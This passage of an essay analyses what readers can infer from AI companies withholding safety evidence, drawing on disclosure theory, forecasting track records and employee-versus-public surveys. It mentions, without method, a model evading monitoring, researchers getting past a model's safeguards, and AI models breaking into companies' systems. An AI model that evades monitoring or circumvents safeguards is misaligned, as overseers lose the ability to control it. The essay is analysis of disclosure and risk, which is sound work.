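A law could remove much of this uncertainty by making companies announce which safety tests they have run, even if they didn't have to publish the scores. Readers would then know when a company was withholding a result, and the unravelling argument would apply again unless the company had other reasons not to publish.

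### How far silence should move a reader

Suppose there are 100 companies, and half have dangerous models. Each company has an 80% chance of having a finding that correctly shows whether its model is dangerous. On average, 40 have an alarming finding, 40 have a reassuring one, and 20 have none. Ten of those 20 have dangerous models without knowing it.

Suppose 50 of 100 companies have dangerous models. If companies publish only reassuring findings, 40 publish and 60 stay silent. The silent companies include all 50 with dangerous models, so a reader should raise her estimate that a silent company's model is dangerous from 50% to 83%. If companies also withhold half of the reassuring findings for security reasons, 80 are silent, including the same 50, and she should raise her estimate only to 63%.

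In general, the weight of silence in favour of danger is

w = ln [ (1 − p × a) / (1 − p × r) ]

where p is the chance that the company has a finding, a is the share of alarming findings it publishes, and r is the share of reassuring ones. Here the weight falls from 1.6 to 0.5 once security also keeps some reassuring findings secret.

A reader who makes this correction is right on average. In the first case, she gives 40 companies a 0% chance of being dangerous and 60 companies 83%, which averages 50%. If she ignored silence and left those 60 companies at 50%, her average would be 30%, which greatly understates the risk. But even with the correction, she still can't tell which of the silent companies have safe models. There are ten of these in the first case, which look dangerous only because they have no finding to publish, and 30 in the second.

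A reader also has to know whether the company wants her to think the risk is high or low. If she thinks it equally likely to hide alarming findings (to avoid regulation) or reassuring ones (to make its technology sound powerful), its silence shouldn't change her estimate of the risk.

Some organisations withhold nearly everything, whatever it shows. MIRI kept most of its research private by default, and the born-secret rule covers both good and bad news about whether Claude can help design a nuclear weapon. In these cases, readers can infer almost nothing from silence. Silence is most informative when a company usually publishes a certain kind of good news and then stops.

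Someone may withhold all evidence so that their silence reveals nothing. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI that knows whether its owner's defences are strong or weak and can prove it to a potential attacker. When the defences are strong, the AI has good reason to prove it. An attacker who expects this takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. On average, the owner would do better if the AI had committed in advance to saying nothing. A government that hides all its test results, including the reassuring ones, gets the same protection, but its own citizens also learn nothing from its silence.

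### Mixed motives

Companies have so many reasons to keep quiet that outsiders can rarely tell which one applies. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats all of these reasons as a private cost of publishing that varies from company to company. Having no evidence counts as an infinite cost. A company publishes if its result would improve its image, compared with staying silent, by more than the cost.

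Suppose readers take silence to mean a safety score of 30. A company that would lose the equivalent of 5 points by publishing will reveal any score above 35. Another company would expose valuable trade secrets by publishing and lose the equivalent of 40 points. It will reveal only scores above 70, so it will withhold even a respectable score of 60.

This helps explain why companies sometimes publish bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues tested their model on the earnings forecasts that managers choose to issue. Many of these forecasts were disappointing, which wouldn't happen if publishing had the same substantial cost for every company. The results suggested that the cost was high on average but varied a lot. A company that publishes an embarrassing fact may therefore simply lose little by publishing it, and could still be hiding something worse. Anthropic's admission about its contractors'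 unfiltered chats is a good sign, but it can't show that the company has disclosed its worst problems.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studies a risk of publishing safety warnings that is specific to races between developers. If a laboratory warns that its model can do something dangerous, people can prepare, but rivals may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, so they keep quiet more often.

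The paper is purely theoretical. In its worked example, 20% of laboratories have found a hazard, and of these, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others publish a warning. A reader who hears no warning from a laboratory should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that it has found a hazard only from 20% to 16%. Among laboratories that have found one, 73% of those that stay silent are advanced, compared with 60% of those that publish. The missing warnings would therefore come disproportionately from the developers whose models matter most, which would bias the public record toward complacency.

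In the same example, rivals speed up after 61% of public warnings. If laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially, that share falls to 8%. Some advanced laboratories switch to the private channel, but public warnings still become more common because they are now less likely to make a rival speed up. Among laboratories with a hazard, the share that warns the public rises from 18% to 21% for the advanced ones and from 28% to 33% for the others.

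### Rivals who could speak up

A reader who can't work out what a company is hiding might hope that one of its opponents will tell her. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when this works. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, the truth comes out if, whatever it is, there is someone who can prove it and wants people to know it. An adversarial trial meets this condition only if both lawyers have seen the same evidence.

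Those who withhold evidence about AI risk have each seen different evidence, so they can't reveal what the others withhold. OpenAI might benefit if the public learned how often Claude evades monitoring, but it doesn't have Anthropic's logs. A sceptic would gladly publish proof that Claude can't help anyone build a bomb, but only the government and perhaps Anthropic know what the weapons experts found. Suppose two opposing lawyers each held half of the documents in a case, and half of each lawyer's documents helped their own side while the rest helped the other. If each showed only the helpful ones, half of the evidence would stay hidden, and their opposed interests would only determine which half.

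Competition brings out more evidence about released models, because rivals and independent researchers can test them and publish the results. Even then, the people who find a flaw may not want to publicise it. When Amazon's researchers found a way around Claude Fable's safeguards, the company called the administration. Former employees come closest to meeting Milgrom and Roberts's condition, since they have seen the company's evidence and some of them want the public to see it too. Contracts that stop them from speaking therefore do a lot of damage to the public record.

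Adding more informed parties can even leave the reader knowing less. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) considers people who start with different opinions and hold different evidence. Each expects further evidence to bring the reader closer, on average, to their own view. If publishing is burdensome, each may therefore leave it to the others. If hiding evidence is penalised instead, the effect can reverse, and each person reveals more because the others do. This is an argument for penalising concealment as well as making publication easier.

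### Too little suspicion, and too much

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory game much like the example with five safety scores. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a more accurate guess, and the first player earned more for a higher guess. By the unravelling argument, a guesser who hears nothing should guess 1.

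The informed players revealed high numbers and hid low ones. Many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. How much the informed players hid depended strongly on how they expected the guessers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average.

The unravelling stops if guessers trust silent players even a little too much. If they guess 2.2 when a player stays silent, a player with a 2 does better by hiding it. The silent players' numbers then average 1.5, so the guess is 0.7 too high. Feedback helped in this experiment, though it didn't help at all in Enke's experiment on unseen numbers. Readers of AI risk reports seldom get such feedback, because withheld evidence rarely becomes public.

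People can also make the opposite mistake. It is broadly true that Soviet planners copied the American Space Shuttle because they suspected it had a secret purpose. In their 2007 history *Energiya-Buran*, Bart Hendrickx and Bert Vis describe how analysts at a Soviet mathematics institute calculated that the Shuttle couldn't deliver the savings NASA had promised. The US was also planning a military launch site in California, and the analysts worried that a Shuttle launched there could pass over major Soviet cities on its first orbit, so they suspected it was a weapon. In 1976 the Soviet government approved its own shuttle, which flew once, without a crew, in 1988.

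The planners were partly right, since the US Air Force had influenced the Shuttle's design and later used it to launch secret satellites. But the promised savings were unrealistic mainly because NASA had been far too optimistic about how cheaply and how often the Shuttle would fly. The planners had found a real flaw in the official explanation and assumed there was a better one.

An AI developer could make the same mistake about a rival's redactions by assuming they hide a breakthrough and rushing to catch up. Developers do react to hints. Ding notes that OpenAI reported starting a project on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough.

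Ordinary readers can overreact too. Suppose a reader treats every silent company in the earlier example as certainly dangerous. If companies hide only alarming findings, her average estimate is 60% instead of the correct 50%. If they also withhold half of the reassuring findings, her average estimate is 80%, which is 30 points too high. A reader who ignored silence would be only 10 points too low in that second case. So when companies have several reasons for secrecy, assuming the worst can mislead a reader more than ignoring silence would.

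### What a note about a redaction adds

An outside reviewer who has read the private version can reduce readers' uncertainty without revealing secrets. The table shows what a reader should believe about one of the 100 companies, depending on what the reviewer says.

| What the reader knows | If the company hides only alarming findings | If it also hides half of the reassuring ones |
|---|---|---|
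| The company has published nothing | 83% | 63% |
| The reviewer adds that it has a finding | 100% | 67% |
| The reviewer adds that it has no finding | 50% | 50% |

Confirming that no finding exists helps a company that has nothing to hide, because readers stop suspecting it. Confirming that a finding does exist shows that it is bad if the company hides only bad news. If the company also withholds findings for other reasons, the confirmation tells readers little, and what they most need to know is which way the finding points. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's August report told readers which way the missing monitoring examples pointed. The Claude model's review of the same report called a redacted incident informative but didn't include which way it pointed.

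A reviewer's silence can be informative if she is free to object. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has cut something important, and a 90% chance that the reviewer would mention such a cut. If the reviewer mentions nothing, the chance that something important was cut falls to about 4%. METR's right to state whether its findings depended on redacted material is therefore valuable even when METR has nothing to report. The right is much less valuable if the company can veto the entire review, and it doesn't cover anything the company never showed the reviewer.

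The company's stated reasons for redactions could also help readers, if they were specific. Readers might reasonably suspect that a passage cut to protect a training method contains evidence of fast progress, and that one cut to protect a safeguard could point either way. Anthropic gave the same commercial reason for every redaction in METR's report, so readers can't sort those redactions this way.

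## Arguments and forecasting evidence on the overall direction

Readers who can't tell what a particular redaction hides can still ask which way pressures bias the public record overall. In 2019, former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor and blogger Scott Alexander argued about a version of this question in the comments on Taylor's essay. They were discussing forecasts rather than secret files, but forecasts are also part of the public record, and anyone who tries to estimate the net effect of people's motives runs into the problem they identified.

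### Adding up the pressures

Taylor listed reasons why people would say that powerful AI is near whether or not it is. An organisation can raise money by promising results soon and defend the promise with secret reasons that nobody can refute. When Gary Marcus publicly criticised the field, other researchers rebuked him on Twitter, and Taylor thought such rebukes distorted the public story toward short timelines. She also mentioned a survey in which most technology executives expected dramatic advances within ten years.

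Alexander accepted that businesses are probably too optimistic about timelines. But most of the people he knew with short timelines worked for nonprofits, so he didn't see why executives' bias should count against them. His main objection was that Taylor had listed the pressures on only one side. He compared her to someone who calls the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and campaign advertising sway its voters, when those influences also sway Republicans. If a capable writer could produce an equally persuasive list whichever way the overall bias ran, the list is not evidence of its direction.

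Taylor replied that she couldn't have written an equally compelling essay about pressures toward long timelines without lying. She wrote that judges hear cases even though a lawyer can argue anything, because some cases turn out stronger than others. She couldn't show that the opposite case was weaker, since that would mean proving a negative.

The comparison with a court supports Alexander's position more than Taylor's, because a judge hears both sides before ruling. Other participants quickly added some of the other side's case, including researchers' fear of another AI winter, and Taylor agreed that people feel pressure to hold mainstream opinions, which then included fairly long timelines. One of Marcus's critics wrote that Taylor had quoted him slightly out of context. The critic was more sceptical of short timelines than Marcus was, so his criticism was poor evidence that the field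 punishes sceptics.

Taylor established that the pressures she described exist, and they remain even though others push the opposite way. Working for a nonprofit doesn't make someone disinterested. Another participant pointed out that universities and think tanks benefit from saying a new technology brings great dangers, because they sell advice about it. But none of this shows which pressures are stronger.

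Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Nobody seems to have published such a survey. Researchers might be reluctant to answer, but there is a standard technique for sensitive questions. Each person privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A yes then reveals little about any one person. If 60% say yes to "I think the risk is higher than I admit in public", about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other ten come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of researchers are hiding that opinion. A second question could ask whether they think the risk is lower than they admit in public.

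The comparison would show whether more researchers hide worries or doubts, but not whether their reasons are good or how much evidence each researcher has.

### The case for complacency

A developer is usually the first to find out that its model has done something dangerous, and often has the most to lose if others do too. Disclosure also tends to hurt the developer more when the problem is more severe. A developer can therefore publish many minor failures and withhold the few that would change a reader's mind.

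Outsiders also can't reproduce what companies see. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimated that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. If he is roughly right, an outsider with access to the same model would still underestimate what it can do for its developer. Publishing benchmark scores would fix this only if they included scores from runs that used about as much computing power as the company does.

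This argument is strongest for misbehaviour and weak safeguards, since no company benefits from being known for either. It is weaker for capability, because a company that seems to be ahead attracts investors and staff. Competition also gives companies a reason to hide their methods, but they can publicise their results without explaining how they got them.

### The case for alarm

Warnings about AI spread more widely than the evidence behind them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) described a public that mostly found AI modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, while many people building it feared that it could destroy humanity. Readers can easily repeat that insiders are terrified, but they can't pass on reasons they never learned, and critics can't find flaws in reasons they haven't seen.

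Readers can also count the same secret evidence several times. Suppose five employees see one internal test result with a weight of 1, meaning it multiplies the odds that the risk is high by about 2.7, and each publicly warns that the risk is high. A reader who starts with a 10% probability of high risk should move to 23%, because there is only one finding. If she treats the warnings as five independent findings, she moves to 94%. She could avoid this mistake if she saw the test result, or if the employees said their warnings were all based on it.

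But a warning without evidence is misleading only if the evidence is weaker than the warning suggests. That is probably true of the order that took Claude Fable offline, since the Amazon report turned out to be less frightening than the government's reaction suggested. In METR's investigation of Anthropic, by contrast, the people who read the hidden evidence became more concerned about the pace of progress. So this argument, like the case for complacency, depends on what the hidden evidence contains. It gives good reason to expect readers to make large errors, but not strong reason to expect those errors to be in one direction.

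Some readers also dismiss warnings they cannot check, especially if they think companies spread fear as marketing. Those readers would then be too calm, even though the warnings were alarming.

### The case that secrecy matters less than it seems

When METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, many readers brought their timelines forward. Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly. He wrote that people with secret information had already been "shouting from the rooftops" that what they knew made the situation look grim, and he asked why readers hadn't assumed that people with such information usually reacted this way.

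Someone who already knows what informed people concluded from the evidence should expect it to be about as bad as their conclusions suggest, so confirming this should change her mind only a little. Readers could also see some of the evidence themselves. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, described what Claude could do in the company's own research. Claude could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and could work out how to solve a loosely described engineering problem, but it was still much worse than people at choosing what to work on. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automation and found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027.

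This argument complicates the other two. The public record includes insiders' testimony, so a reader who takes the whole record at face value has already taken their warnings into account. Secrecy might then have biased the record very little. Readers who discount the warnings are making their own mistake rather than being misled by a gap in the record.

Readers had sensible reasons to discount insiders' claims. A company about to sell shares might announce astonishing progress whether or not it had made any, so the announcement alone is weak evidence. Insiders also disagree with each other, and readers could tell which ones to believe if they saw the hidden evidence. Words like "grim" aren't numerical estimates. Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its research was also more reassuring than its private one. The acceleration surprised even METR's team, so it seems harsh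 to blame everyone else for missing it.

Mowshowitz is probably right that many people should have been less surprised. Secrecy still does damage if people can easily mistake a public conclusion for an advertisement.

### What forecasters got wrong

None of these arguments measures the size of the bias, but forecasts offer an indirect test. If the public record understates AI's capabilities or rate of progress, people who rely on it should predict too little progress, and people with access to unpublished evidence should forecast more accurately.

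Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored about 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and Todd thought their error was small.

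Several of the questions came from LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. The time horizon in the table is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
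| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
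| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast was the furthest off. In December 2024, researchers who had published at leading conferences thought AI would take about 30 years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years later. Todd himself had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

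Forecasters didn't underestimate everything. Todd and most others expected no large effect on employment or economic output by late 2026, and there hasn't been one. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies for the end of 2026 may be too high.

### Missing evidence or ignored evidence

Secrecy could explain the order of the groups, since company leaders can see unreleased models, some AI experts hear about them, and superforecasters mostly can't see them. But the groups also differ in how closely they follow AI, and much of what outsiders missed was already public.

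Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 he could see that progress had been faster since 2024, but he didn't know whether this would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. If scores rise along a steady curve of the kind he describes, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who treats the first step as a gain of two points will expect a model at 10% to reach only 12%.

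He corrected both mistakes with published data by the end of 2025, and reports that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If secrecy had been his main problem, studying public trends more carefully shouldn't have helped so much. He is one forecaster and didn't quantify the improvement, but his experience suggests that a good part of the error came from how people read the record.

Superforecasters may have had a similar problem. Forecasters commonly start with how often something has happened in the past and are wary of predictions that this time will be different. This method works well for elections and wars, but it makes them slow to accept that a trend is accelerating, even when nobody is withholding evidence from them.

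Secrecy could still have made this worse, because companies see the newest data on a trend before anyone else. A better test would compare people with similar expertise and forecasting records, some with access to companies' private data and some without. Todd's groups differ in too many other ways for this comparison, and he was scoring forecasts rather than running an experiment.

### Bold forecasts in a fast period

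Company leaders benefit from bold predictions. Their forecasts may have been close to the outcome because they knew more, or because they always predict rapid progress and this time it happened. It is hard to tell which from a single 18-month period. The forecasting questions also don't provide much independent evidence, since one general acceleration in AI progress would make most of the cautious forecasts wrong together.

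Todd's verdict on the leaders is also more lenient than it sounds. By his rule of thumb, developments they predicted in six months took six to 18 months. At the slow end, progress was a third as fast as they had predicted.

AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that tracks the loudest public predictions, reports a harsher count in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By August 2026 it had settled five predictions and counted four as misses. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code, Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five forecasts chosen for their loudness are a poor sample. The site also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, whereas Todd treats it as a near success. Amodei's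 prediction, for example, missed its date, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's new code.

Some people who left the companies have also predicted faster progress than occurred. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee who refused to sign its non-criticism agreement, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI rapidly takes over its own development. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, found that progress on measurable questions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. These figures overstate the authors' error, because the scenario described the single course of events they thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecast. The scenario was still one of the most accurate forecasts that Todd looked at.

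Bold forecasters can also be right when experts disagree with them. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent success in mathematics, according to Todd. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt's stake in the industry was a reason to be suspicious of his forecast, but it did not affect what AI would be able to do.

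### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its employees and US adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the employees expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the US adults. Yet the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

Park (2026) explains in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the survey, that 1,334 employees and 10,980 members of the public were asked when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from everyday emails to the Nobel-level discovery. The public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. The percentages exclude these people. Most of the gap would remain even if 21% gave that answer on the Nobel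 question, since counting all of them as expecting the discovery would raise the public's figure only to about 52%, and counting none of them would lower it to about 31%.

Anthropic's employees can use models that the public can't. If those models were already doing things that outsiders believed impossible, the staff would probably have rated AI's current abilities much higher than outsiders did. They didn't, so a hidden leap in present capability is a poor explanation for the gap. But a question about whether AI matches a professional at a broad type of task is too coarse to detect a lead as small as the one Anthropic disclosed for its internal Model 2. The staff might also know something about the speed of progress that wouldn't affect their answers about present abilities.

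The groups did differ in how much time they thought AI saves. Among people who use it at work, 26% of US adults said a suitable task takes at most a quarter of the time with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. More than half of the staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs.

Sacher and colleagues also found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. According to Park, the researchers concluded that the groups have similar theories about the job market but different experiences of AI.

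The experiences are certainly different. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, the AI agents employees were interacting with worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Working like this every day could be enough to make someone expect a great deal from AI by 2030, even without seeing a secret benchmark.

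This kind of experience is only partly hidden. Another company could buy access to Claude and reorganise its work in the same way, but outsiders couldn't see what had happened at Anthropic until it published these figures in October. The staff may also be unusual in ways unrelated to evidence. People who expect little from AI are unlikely to take a job at Anthropic, and its employees have a financial interest in its success. The public's expectations may be moving toward theirs. When the pollsters repeated the survey in September with a new sample, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

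### Expecting less from AI but fearing it more

Someone can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still overestimate the harm. In surveys from 2024, Pew Research Center found experts far more positive than the public about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs, although both groups worried about lax government oversight. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that many people think AI will weaken basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it. In October 2026 the public mood was still poor. Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reported a score of 42 out of 100 on an index of attitudes to AI, based on a survey of over 7,300 US adults.

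Most of these surveys aren't about catastrophe, and someone who fears for her job may never have thought about AI helping to build a biological weapon. Pew's experts are also not the same people as the frightened insiders at the leading companies. But the surveys do show that people with low expectations can still be concerned about AI.

A rough way to separate the two is

chance of catastrophe = chance of very powerful AI × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

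Forecasting contests mostly test the first of two factors in the overall risk, the chance that very powerful AI arrives by some date. Suppose a reader puts that chance at 30%, and the chance that such AI would then cause a catastrophe at 10%, for an overall risk of 3%. Unpublished evidence about the pace of progress persuades her to raise the first figure to 60%. If unpublished safety techniques also lead her to halve the second figure to 5%, the overall risk is still 3%. If unpublished incidents instead lead her to double it to 20%, the overall risk rises to 12%.

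The factors are partly linked. If AI arrives sooner, people have less time to make it safe, so faster progress is usually some evidence for a higher second figure as well. Todd's results are therefore moderately relevant to catastrophic risk, but nobody can work out how relevant from a FrontierMath score.

Nobody can score forecasts of an event that hasn't happened, but forecasters could predict lesser signs of danger, such as how many times AI models will break into real companies' systems in the coming year. If outsiders kept guessing too low, that would be much better evidence that the public record understates the risk. However, AI developers would have to supply most of the answers, so a low count could mean that break-ins were rare or that developers had stopped reporting them.
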